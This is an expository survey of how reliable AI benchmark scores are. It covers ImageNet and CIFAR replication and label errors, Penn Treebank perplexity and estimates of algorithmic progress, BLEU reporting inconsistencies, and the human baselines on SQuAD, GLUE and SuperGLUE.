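ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test. But there were too few duplicates to change the overall error rate much. When Barz and Denzler replaced them with new images and retested six models, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Their abstract reports a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but that figure is the relative increase in error. Only two models swapped ranks, and they had been 0.01 points apart. ResNet-110's accuracy fell by more than eight points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and duplicates explain about half a point of that.

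### The dispute over the ImageNet fall

How far accuracy fell on ImageNet depends heavily on how the team chose among correctly labeled pictures. At least ten workers had judged whether each picture showed its class, and the share who said yes is called the picture's selection frequency. The team built three versions of the test from the same pool.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
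|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The headline fall comes from the matched version, which should have been the fairest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the matching went wrong because ten votes give only a noisy estimate. They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair ones will also show ten heads and count as matches, but they will not keep landing heads. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than the ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a selection. A candidate with seven votes out of ten was therefore more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same number.

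To test this, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones that were supposed to match them. They then reweighted by the new votes to estimate how models would have scored on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. This cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 votes are still noisy, so they corrected for the remaining bias in two ways. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

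The reply is convincing about the direction of the bias, which also appears in the first team's data, where matching with five votes instead of ten widens the gap from 12 points to 14. The size of the remaining gap is less certain because it depends on the method. Even if all 3.6 points were adaptation, they would be a small part of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet. The correction also lowers the slope between old and new accuracy to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to about one point on the new images. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the first team matched search words instead of votes.

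For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people in a year-long experiment. The five first annotated 40,000 images from the old and new tests, allowing several correct classes per image, and then took the full 1,000-class test. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best person, five years after the first claims that a model had beaten the 5.1% human error rate. On the 590 classes of objects, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original test and about 10% higher on the rebuilt one. People did equally well on both tests, while every model did worse on the new one. This can be true alongside the vote bias, because the new pictures were less obvious to hurried workers, which apparently lowered the models' accuracy but not that of trained people.

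### Checking the labels

Testing on new pictures cannot reveal a fault that the old and new tests share. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, as for the original, workers answered yes or no to one proposed class, and each picture had a single label. A worker asked only about "passenger car" may accept it for a school bus, without knowing that "school bus" is also a class. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

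Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabeled the validation images with these faults in mind. They used the original labels and the predictions of six varied models to propose classes for each image. They kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight proposals side by side. After dropping 3,163 images with no acceptable label, the team had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

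| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| NASNet-Large | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

Judged against the new labels, the two best models were slightly more accurate than the original labels. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 21.9 points on both sets of labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it rose by 10.1 points on the original labels but only 5.8 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues fitted lines to the models and found that a one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels in the lower-scoring half and 0.51 in the higher-scoring half. The exact ratios depend on which models are included. The relationship also weakens in log-odds,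 where the early gain was larger on the new labels (1.19 against 1.02) and the later gain was smaller (0.54 against 0.75), so the percentage scale does not explain the weakening. The new labels also contain mistakes, which may lower the top scores and explain part of it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten datasets. They flagged items for which a model confidently predicted another class, and asked five workers about each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it.

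| Benchmark | Items flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These are minimum figures, because nobody checked most of the unflagged items. Experts found problems with 16% of a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, which suggests a total closer to 20%. Much of that total is pictures with two valid labels. The latest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), puts wrong labels at about 12% and images with several valid labels at 33.3%. The estimates differ partly because the teams count different things as errors.

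### How a model gains on the original labels alone

A model can score higher on the original labels without recognising more objects. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, each shows both a computer and a monitor, and the original label is whichever word the collectors typed into the search engine. A model that recognises both objects every time and names one at random would score about 50 on the original labels and 100 on corrected labels that accept either answer. A second model recognises the same objects but has also learned that close-ups of the screen are usually labelled "monitor". It might score 80 on the original labels and would still score 100 on the corrected ones. The training labels come from the same collection process, so a model has many examples from which to learn such patterns.

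Beyer and colleagues found this pattern in real results. For ImageNet's "desktop computer" class, choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and the older VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time, so the pattern was not new. But across 253 such ambiguous classes, the best recent models matched the original label clearly more often than random choice would.

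Models can also learn to repeat labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues isolated 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which workers agreed on a better label and ranked 34 models on them. NASNet-Large came first on the wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The size of this reversal may be unreliable, because a ResNet-50 proposed the corrections, which may favour similar networks, and two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked 2nd and 28th. They report the same trend for CIFAR-10, but on only 18 pictures.

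The effect on the whole test is also small, because these pictures are 2.9% of the validation set. They add about 0.4 points to NASNet-Large's overall lead over ResNet-18 when scored on the wrong labels, and would subtract about 0.5 points if the labels were corrected. The ranking of the 34 models on the full test therefore stayed essentially the same after Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors.

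Recent models gained less on the relabeled ImageNet test than on the one rebuilt with new pictures, probably because they had learned quirks of the original labeling. From ResNet-152 to NASNet-Large, accuracy rose by about 4 points on the original test and 5 on the new pictures, but by less than 3 on the new labels. The new pictures were labeled with the old method, so a model that had learned its quirks would benefit on both the original and rebuilt tests. Volkov and colleagues found similar evidence in 2026. Their corrected labels raised the accuracy of models trained on labeled images by at most 1.2%, but raised that of general models that handle both text and images by 5% to 6%. The general models may have had less exposure to ImageNet's labeling quirks.

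### Rankings and score levels

ResNet-152 scores about 78% on the original ImageNet test, 67% on the new images and 85% with the corrected labels, so its score on one test is a poor predictor of how often it would be right elsewhere. Its rank is more stable, at 21st on both the original test and the new images. AlexNet came 64th on both.

Later work on benchmark validity broadly supports relying on model rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a comparison of 16 ImageNet networks whose order hardly changed on other image benchmarks. They also cite an experiment in which six well-known designs produced similar gains when trained on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet. They accept stable rankings as enough for tracking engineering progress. They also note that rankings are largely the same whether scoring counts a model's first guess, its first five guesses or several valid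 labels, but that the gains between models shrink when several labels count.

Rankings are most stable among models whose accuracies are far apart, and much of this evidence covers a wide range of accuracies. Rankings near the top are less dependable. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.8 points on the original ImageNet labels and by 0.01 on the new ones. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, one model with 96.6% original accuracy fell four places and another with 96.9% rose three. Adding Cutout, a training method that hides part of each picture, improved one network by 0.1 points on the original CIFAR-10 test and 1.6 on the new one. A record that beats the last by a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence of a better model, and a useful method can produce only a small gain on the original test.

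The accuracy gaps between models, which determine the measured pace of progress, carry over to the new tests less well than the models' ranking does. On the original labels, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points a year from AlexNet in 2012 to ResNet-152 in 2015, and by 2.5 points a year from then to Noisy Student in 2019. On the corrected labels, the early pace is the same but the later pace is 1.4 points a year, so the slowdown after 2015 is sharper. The early gains and the slowdown also appear on the new test images.

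## Penn Treebank and WMT: language modelling and translation scores

In the two main language benchmark series of the period, researchers scored language models by perplexity and translation systems by BLEU. Nobody knows the best achievable value of either measure, whereas accuracy on an image test cannot exceed 100%.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

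perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of words in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the earlier words. If a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Giving 10,000 words equal probability results in a perplexity of 10,000.

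A perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word with certainty, which is impossible with real text. Eckersley and Nasser cite Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate, from experiments with people, that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, that range corresponds to perplexities of about 10 to 140. The range is far too wide to set a useful limit on performance, and the best models of 2012 were already within it.

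Log-odds are not useful without a known ceiling. The usual alternative is the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which models are also trained to reduce. On this scale, a fall in perplexity from 100 to 80 counts the same as a fall from 50 to 40.

### The Penn Treebank series

The Penn Treebank is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that linguists annotated for grammar. The version used for language modelling has about 930,000 training words, 82,000 test words and a vocabulary of 10,000. It has no capital letters or punctuation, and a placeholder replaces every rare word.

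*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) lists the results below from 2014 to 2016 and the first two from 2017. The others come from the papers that introduced the models.

| Year | Model | Main change | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Recurrent network with topic information | Averaged with older models | 92.0 |
| 2014 | Large LSTM | Dropout | 78.4 |
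| 2016 | LSTM | Variational dropout, shared word vectors | 69.0 |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network | Deeper step from word to word | 65.4 |
| 2016 | NAS | Network found by automated search | 62.4 |
| 2017 | Retuned LSTM | Automated tuning | 58.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | More kinds of regularisation | 57.3 |
| 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes | More flexible output layer | 54.4 |
| 2017 | The same, with dynamic evaluation | Learning during the test | 47.7 |
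| 2018 | FRAGE, with dynamic evaluation | Better vectors for rare words | 46.5 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Extra training data | 35.8 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Extra training data | 20.5 |

Before neural networks, the standard method was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it (*A Survey on Neural Network Language Models*, 2019). A recurrent network instead reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The LSTM (1997) adds gates that control what the summary keeps. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise the text, a serious risk with so few training words. Variational dropout switches off the same parts at every step. Sharing word vectors means using one table of numbers both to read words and to predict them.

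Perplexity on Penn Treebank halved from 2012 to 2018, falling by 14 to 16 points in each two-year period. Nearly seven of the last 16 points came from dynamic evaluation, which lets a model keep learning from the test text during evaluation. The method is a legitimate way to predict text, but it changes the test conditions, so records set with it should be listed separately from those set without it.

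### Retuning the older networks

By 2016 the published results suggested that new kinds of recurrent network had overtaken the LSTM. Melis and colleagues suspected that the difference came from tuning. A network's score depends on settings such as the learning rate and dropout, and each research team had chosen these with its own code and budget. Melis and colleagues therefore tuned three designs with the same automated tuner, which tried well over a thousand combinations of settings, and set equal limits on the number of parameters.

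| Design | Best published result at 24 to 28 million parameters | Retuned at 24 million |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 59.6, better than the 54-million-parameter NAS network that had held the record. Chance does not explain the reversal, since results varied by about 0.4 when Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points, and they judged a gap of 1.0 to be statistically robust.

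Between 2014 and 2016 the record perplexity fell by 16.0 points. An LSTM with better dropout and shared word vectors accounts for 9.4 of them, and the new designs appeared to add the other 6.6. The retuned LSTM reached a lower perplexity than any of the published results it was meant to check, so the fall was real, but those 6.6 points, about two fifths of the total, are no longer evidence that the new designs were better. The 9.4 points are well supported, since removing shared word vectors from the best LSTM raised its perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2, and removing variational dropout raised it to 64.5.

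The results on other tests are less clear. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, the retuned LSTM reached 65.9, against 87.7 for the best comparable earlier result. On Enwik8, where models predict Wikipedia text character by character, it fell slightly short of the record, though it trained for only about a tenth as long as the record holder. Melis and colleagues concede that their setup might favour LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it harder than anyone had tuned the old baseline. This problem is common in such research because a team has much more reason to tune its own model well than a rival's.

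Herel and Mikolov (2023), in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, report that published language-model results are often very difficult to reproduce in full. They improved the best scores on various benchmarks by up to 10% by combining the predictions of several models. A model that does not hold the record can therefore still have learned something that the record holder has not, but the series of record scores does not reflect this.

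### Why GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke the series

GPT-2 and GPT-3, two large transformers from OpenAI, lowered the log of perplexity by 0.82 in two years, more than the 0.68 of the preceding six. Their results come from a different experiment than the earlier ones, so a chart that joins all the points shows a sudden acceleration that may be misleading.

The earlier models learned only from the benchmark's own 930,000 words. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit (an open reconstruction of this dataset holds about 9 billion tokens), and GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens. Neither was trained on the Penn Treebank's training set. Their scores show that a model trained on enough general text can predict newspaper prose better than a specialised model trained on very little text. This was an important discovery, but the scores do not show whether methods for learning from a small text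 had improved.

The unit of prediction also changed, because GPT models predict tokens, which are often only pieces of words. If a model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4 per piece but 16 per word. A fair comparison has to divide the total log-probability by the number of original words. Formatting also affects perplexity, because a model trained on ordinary web pages has had little exposure to text without capitals or punctuation, or with placeholders for rare words. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues found that undoing some of the benchmarks' formatting improved GPT-2's perplexities by 2.5 to 5 points.

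A third difficulty is that training text collected from the web may contain the test itself. Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), left out GPT-3's scores on several Wikipedia-based tests because the training data contained those tests. They kept the Penn Treebank because its articles predate the modern web. That makes overlap less likely, though old newspaper articles can appear online later.

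### The compute needed for a given perplexity

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) included the amount of data in their analysis instead of leaving out models with extra data. They covered 2012 to 2023 and built on the statistical approach that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for ImageNet. They gathered over 400 models with perplexities on the Penn Treebank or two WikiText benchmarks, most from about 200 papers and 25 from their own tests. About 231 had the necessary details, and the main analysis used at most three models from any paper.

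Their preferred equation predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the publication date Y:

L = A/(N_eff)^α + B/(D_eff)^β

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

A and B are constants for each benchmark, and α and β describe how quickly larger models and more data reduce the loss. The rates a and b represent algorithmic progress, which makes each parameter or token count for more in later years than in the reference year Y₀. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

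Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 2,800 from 2012 to 2020, but the interval gives factors from 105 to 2.6 million. The ImageNet estimate is similar and becomes just as imprecise when compounded. Ho and colleagues attribute about 75% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2 to the greater compute used for larger models and more data, and 25% to algorithms. For GPT-3, the algorithm share is 19%.

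The estimated rate implies a saving of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, but this is an extrapolation, as Ho and colleagues observe no gain of even 10,000 times directly in their data. Later work has widened the uncertainty. After a data update, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, or a halving every 20 months to every 2 months. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the equation treats all laboratories as having the same algorithms in a given year. A laboratory probably decides how much compute to use based on how well its methods do in small trials. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes to data some gains that came from the methods. Epoch AI accepts that, because of such biases, the true rate could be as much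 as nine times slower than the estimate, but thinks they could also make the estimate too low.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the savings came from by training small models with individual improvements removed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two in compute. A modern transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, far less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate savings.

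However, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At a demanding loss target it was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM, and by extrapolation about 77 times as efficient at the compute levels of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. They attribute 88% of this gain, on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which researchers adopted in 2022. Only the switch to transformers falls within 2012 to 2020.

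If this is right, the smooth halving roughly every eight months is misleading. One invention became more valuable as compute budgets grew, and a statistical model that tracks progress only by date shows this as steady improvement. The measured rate then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same sequence of recent transformers improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an earlier transformer. The weakest part of their analysis is the extrapolation from tiny LSTMs across about five orders of magnitude in compute. They also note that nobody has studied the scaling of LSTMs closely, so better settings might narrow the gap, a serious possibility given the retuning study.

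Better training text is the other candidate explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that from 2022 to 2024 the core training methods barely changed while data quality rose. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with every combination of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Judging by their combined yearly rate, the two together reduced it by a factor of only about 15, compared with the 44 expected from multiplying the separate factors. Patel and Han scored the models on fairly easy questions because perplexity is not comparable between models trained on different text.

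This conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues less than it may seem to. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, so their period excludes the switch to transformers, and both teams find that the many smaller changes to methods saved little at small scale. Better training text cannot explain the Penn Treebank records up to 2018, because those models all learned from the same text. For later years, a good deal of the progress counted as "algorithmic" in these estimates probably came from data cleaning. Scale remained the larger influence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and attribute 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

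### BLEU and the WMT series

BLEU compares a machine translation with one or more human translations of the same text. It calculates the share of the machine's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human translations. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, which falls sharply if any of them is low, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100.

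If a human translator writes "the meeting begins at nine tomorrow" and the machine writes "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow", the meaning is identical, but only five of the six words match, along with three of the five word pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. Since good translators choose different words, even an excellent translation scores far below 100. The score also depends on how many human translations the output is compared with. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that one system's English to Finnish output scored 22.04 against one human translation and 25.25 against two.

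The best-known series uses the English-to-German news test from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). The first three rows are the records in Eckersley and Nasser's list, which ends in May 2017, and the last two come from the systems' own papers.

| Date | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Edinburgh's phrase-based system | 20.7 |
| September 2016 | Google's neural system | 26.3 |
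| May 2017 | Convolutional networks, averaged | 26.4 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 |
| August 2018 | Transformer with extra German text | 35.0 |

The phrase-based system pieced translations together from a large table of matching phrases. Google's system used LSTMs to read the whole sentence and then write the translation word by word. The rise between the two was less sudden than it appears in the results table, which omits some neural results from 2015, including a score of 23.0. The last system belongs in a separate column, like the later ImageNet records, because its developers trained it on many extra sentence pairs, which they made by using a reverse translator to turn a large amount of German text into artificial English.

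### Why BLEU scores from different papers often do not compare

The scoring program splits the text into words before scoring it, and researchers differ in how they separate punctuation and compound words and in whether they ignore capital letters. Post scored the same translations under several common schemes. The results differed by up to 1.8 points for German to English and 0.8 for English to German, and ignoring capitals added about another half a point. Post could not tell from the papers whether the scores of Google's system and the transformer took capitals into account. The WMT 2014 English to German test also exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many papers do not specify which they used.

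These differences are large enough to affect comparisons in the table. The record of May 2017 beat the previous one by less than a tenth of a point, a margin too small to be meaningful if the two teams prepared the text differently. The transformer's lead of two points is larger than any formatting effect that Post measured for this language pair, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The developers of the 2018 system reported 35.0 with their own preparation of the text and 33.8 with SacreBLEU, the standard program that Post released.

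Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked how 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 compared systems and found that practice got worse over the decade. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems built or tested on different data. Statistical testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

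In their own experiments, discarding training sentences longer than 60 word pieces, instead of 120, lowered an English to German system's score from 30.9 to 26.6 BLEU. Papers seldom mention this step, yet its effect is about three quarters as large as the gain from 2014 to September 2016. In another experiment, replacing one sentence of a translation with a word repeated 10,000 times lowered the score by 6.8 BLEU points, but a significance test found no reliable difference between the two versions.

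Even a carefully computed BLEU score only approximates translation quality. In the 2020 WMT contest for Japanese to English, one system led by 1.1 BLEU, but human judges preferred another, which also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares runs of characters. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics from the decade, but later translation papers at the main conferences never used most of them. Nearly three quarters of the papers relied on BLEU alone. Looking beyond translation, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, found that BLEU was the only metric reported in 80.2% of the cases where it appeared in a large database of results.

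The most reliable evidence of progress in translation therefore comes from tests in which one team runs both the old and new systems. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for English to French is weaker because they calculated it from published scores and estimates of training compute. By their estimate, a transformer from 2017 needed 61 times less training compute than a network from 2014 to reach the same BLEU score. That would mean the compute needed halved about every six months, compared with every 16 months in their ImageNet study, but the figure is based on a single pair of systems.

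## SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE: language tests passed within a few years

From 2016, researchers relied on reading tests as well as perplexity and BLEU. In these tests, a model answers questions about a passage or judges how two sentences relate. Models exceeded the human baselines on SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE within two and a half years of each test's launch.

### The four tests

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in June 2016. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One paragraph mentions water vapor that "falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" A model answers by selecting words from the paragraph, in this case "gravity".

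SQuAD has two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a listed answer. F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the listed answer and the share of the listed answer's words that the model marked. If the listed answer is "movement of monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough", those shares are 100% and 50%, so F1 is 67 and exact match is 0.

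Every question in this first version, later numbered 1.1, has an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model asked for the name of the 1937 treaty should decline to answer, not give the name of the 1940 act. About half the test questions have no answer in the paragraph, so a model that always declines scores 48.9 F1.

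*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) followed SQuAD in April 2018 and combined nine existing tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples. The largest, MultiNLI, tests inference. A model has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "I don't care" contradicts the hypothesis "I care". The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. Because these include accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, the log-odds of the average have no clear meaning.

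SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, has eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE, with training sets of 250 to 101,000 examples. In one item, the model must choose whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) dropped candidate tasks that were too easy for the models of the day or too hard for people without long training, so the gap between models and people at launch was wide partly because of how the tasks were selected.

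### From launch to the human baseline

BERT, a transformer from Google, dominates these series. In a first stage, called pretraining, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They hid some of the words and had the network predict them from the text on both sides, a variant of the language modelling that Penn Treebank measures. They then adjusted the whole network to each task using that task's labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors. ELMo and GPT had used pretraining earlier, but neither combined the text before and after a word as thoroughly.

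The scores below come from the papers that introduced the tests and models, with a few from later papers that recorded the state of the art. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores.

| Test and human baseline | Date | System | Score | BERT or a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (91.2) | June 2016 | Logistic regression | 51.0 | no |
| | By October 2016 | Match-LSTM | 70.3 | no |
| | November 2016 | Best published model | 77.8 | no |
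| | July 2017 | Best system | 84.7 | no |
| | October 2018 | BERT, several averaged | 93.2 | yes |
| SQuAD 2.0 (89.5) | June 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 66.3 | no |
| | October 2018 | BERT | 83.1 | yes |
| | June 2020 | DeBERTa | 90.7 | yes |
| GLUE (87.1) | April 2018 | LSTM with ELMo | 70.0 | no |
| | By October 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | no |
| | October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | yes |
| | May 2019 | BERT trained on many tasks | 83.9 | yes |
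| | July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | yes |
| SuperGLUE (89.8) | May 2019 | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | yes |
| | By January 2021 | T5 | 89.3 | yes |
| | January 2021 | DeBERTa | 89.9 | yes |

These dates give an upper limit on the time from each benchmark's launch to the first system passing its human baseline, because an unlisted system may have passed it earlier.

| Test | Launch | Baseline passed by | Time |
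|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | October 2018 | 28 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | June 2020 | 24 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | July 2019 | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 20 months |

Systems had passed the SQuAD 1.1 human baseline on exact match by June 2018, before BERT existed. BERT also added little to the best F1 score. The best system without it scored 91.7 in December 2018, already above the human score, so BERT accounts for 1.5 of the 42 points gained since the benchmark's launch. F1 rose 33.7 points in the first 13 months and 8.5 in the next 15. The slowdown is much milder when measured by error, since the first period closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score and the second closed 56% of what was left.

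BERT's effect is clearer on GLUE, where it raised the record by 7.7 points in one step. The last gains in the record depend heavily on a single task, WNLI, in which systems identify the noun a pronoun refers to. Until 2019, no system beat the 65.1% scored by always choosing the more common answer. Then researchers found a way to generate extra training examples, and accuracy reached 90.4%. Because WNLI is one of nine tasks, that 25.3-point gain adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score. If XLNet gained the full 2.8 points, they account for more than half of the 4.5-point rise between May and July 2019, and without them XLNet would have scored below the human baseline.

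### How the human baselines were measured

At least three workers marked an answer to each SQuAD test question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues treated the second worker's answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. The human F1 was 86.8 on the first release and 91.2 on version 1.1. Most of what counted as human error was disagreement about where an answer begins and ends. A model can learn the usual boundaries from the 87,599 training questions. Its answer was also compared with all the listed answers, while the human attempt was compared with one fewer.

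Measuring human performance differently shifts the date when models overtook people on SQuAD by more than a year. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, a score that models passed between November 2016 and July 2017. In a 2017 experiment, a majority vote of three workers scored 92.6 on a sample of 1,000 questions. By that standard, BERT's averaged system would have been the only one to beat people in 2018.

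GLUE had no overall human score until Nangia and Bowman published one in *Human vs. Muppet* in May 2019. Their workers saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then labelled up to 500 test items. The majority answer among five workers counted as the human answer. XLNet beat the resulting score of 87.1 within about six weeks. Nangia and Bowman reasonably describe their figure as conservative, since their workers scored 66.4 on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3.

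A model can outscore people partly because it has seen far more labelled examples. On the GLUE task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored 72.1 F1 and the workers scored 59.5. Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched the supplied labels, whereas BERT could learn from 364,000 labelled pairs. When they kept only items on which all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT on GLUE as a whole grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This selection favors people by removing items that confused them, but it also removes some items with unclear labels. With only 500 labelled examples per task, BERT's GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

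*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that SuperGLUE's human baselines are unreliable too. Wang and colleagues took four of them from earlier papers and measured the rest on samples of 100 test items, again with a majority vote of five workers. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which people scored 89.0%, a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about six points either way, which alone could move the SuperGLUE average by 0.8 points. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a lead over people of 0.1 points for a single model and 0.5 for several averaged together.

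The average also lets strength on one task offset weakness on others. People scored 100% on two SuperGLUE tasks but averaged only 67 on MultiRC, where each question can have several right answers and one of the two metrics requires getting all of them. A model could score two points below people on each of the other seven tasks and still match their overall average by scoring 14 points above them on MultiRC.

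### Tests for shortcuts

Three groups of researchers studied how the models got their scores and found that many correct answers did not require reading in the ordinary sense.

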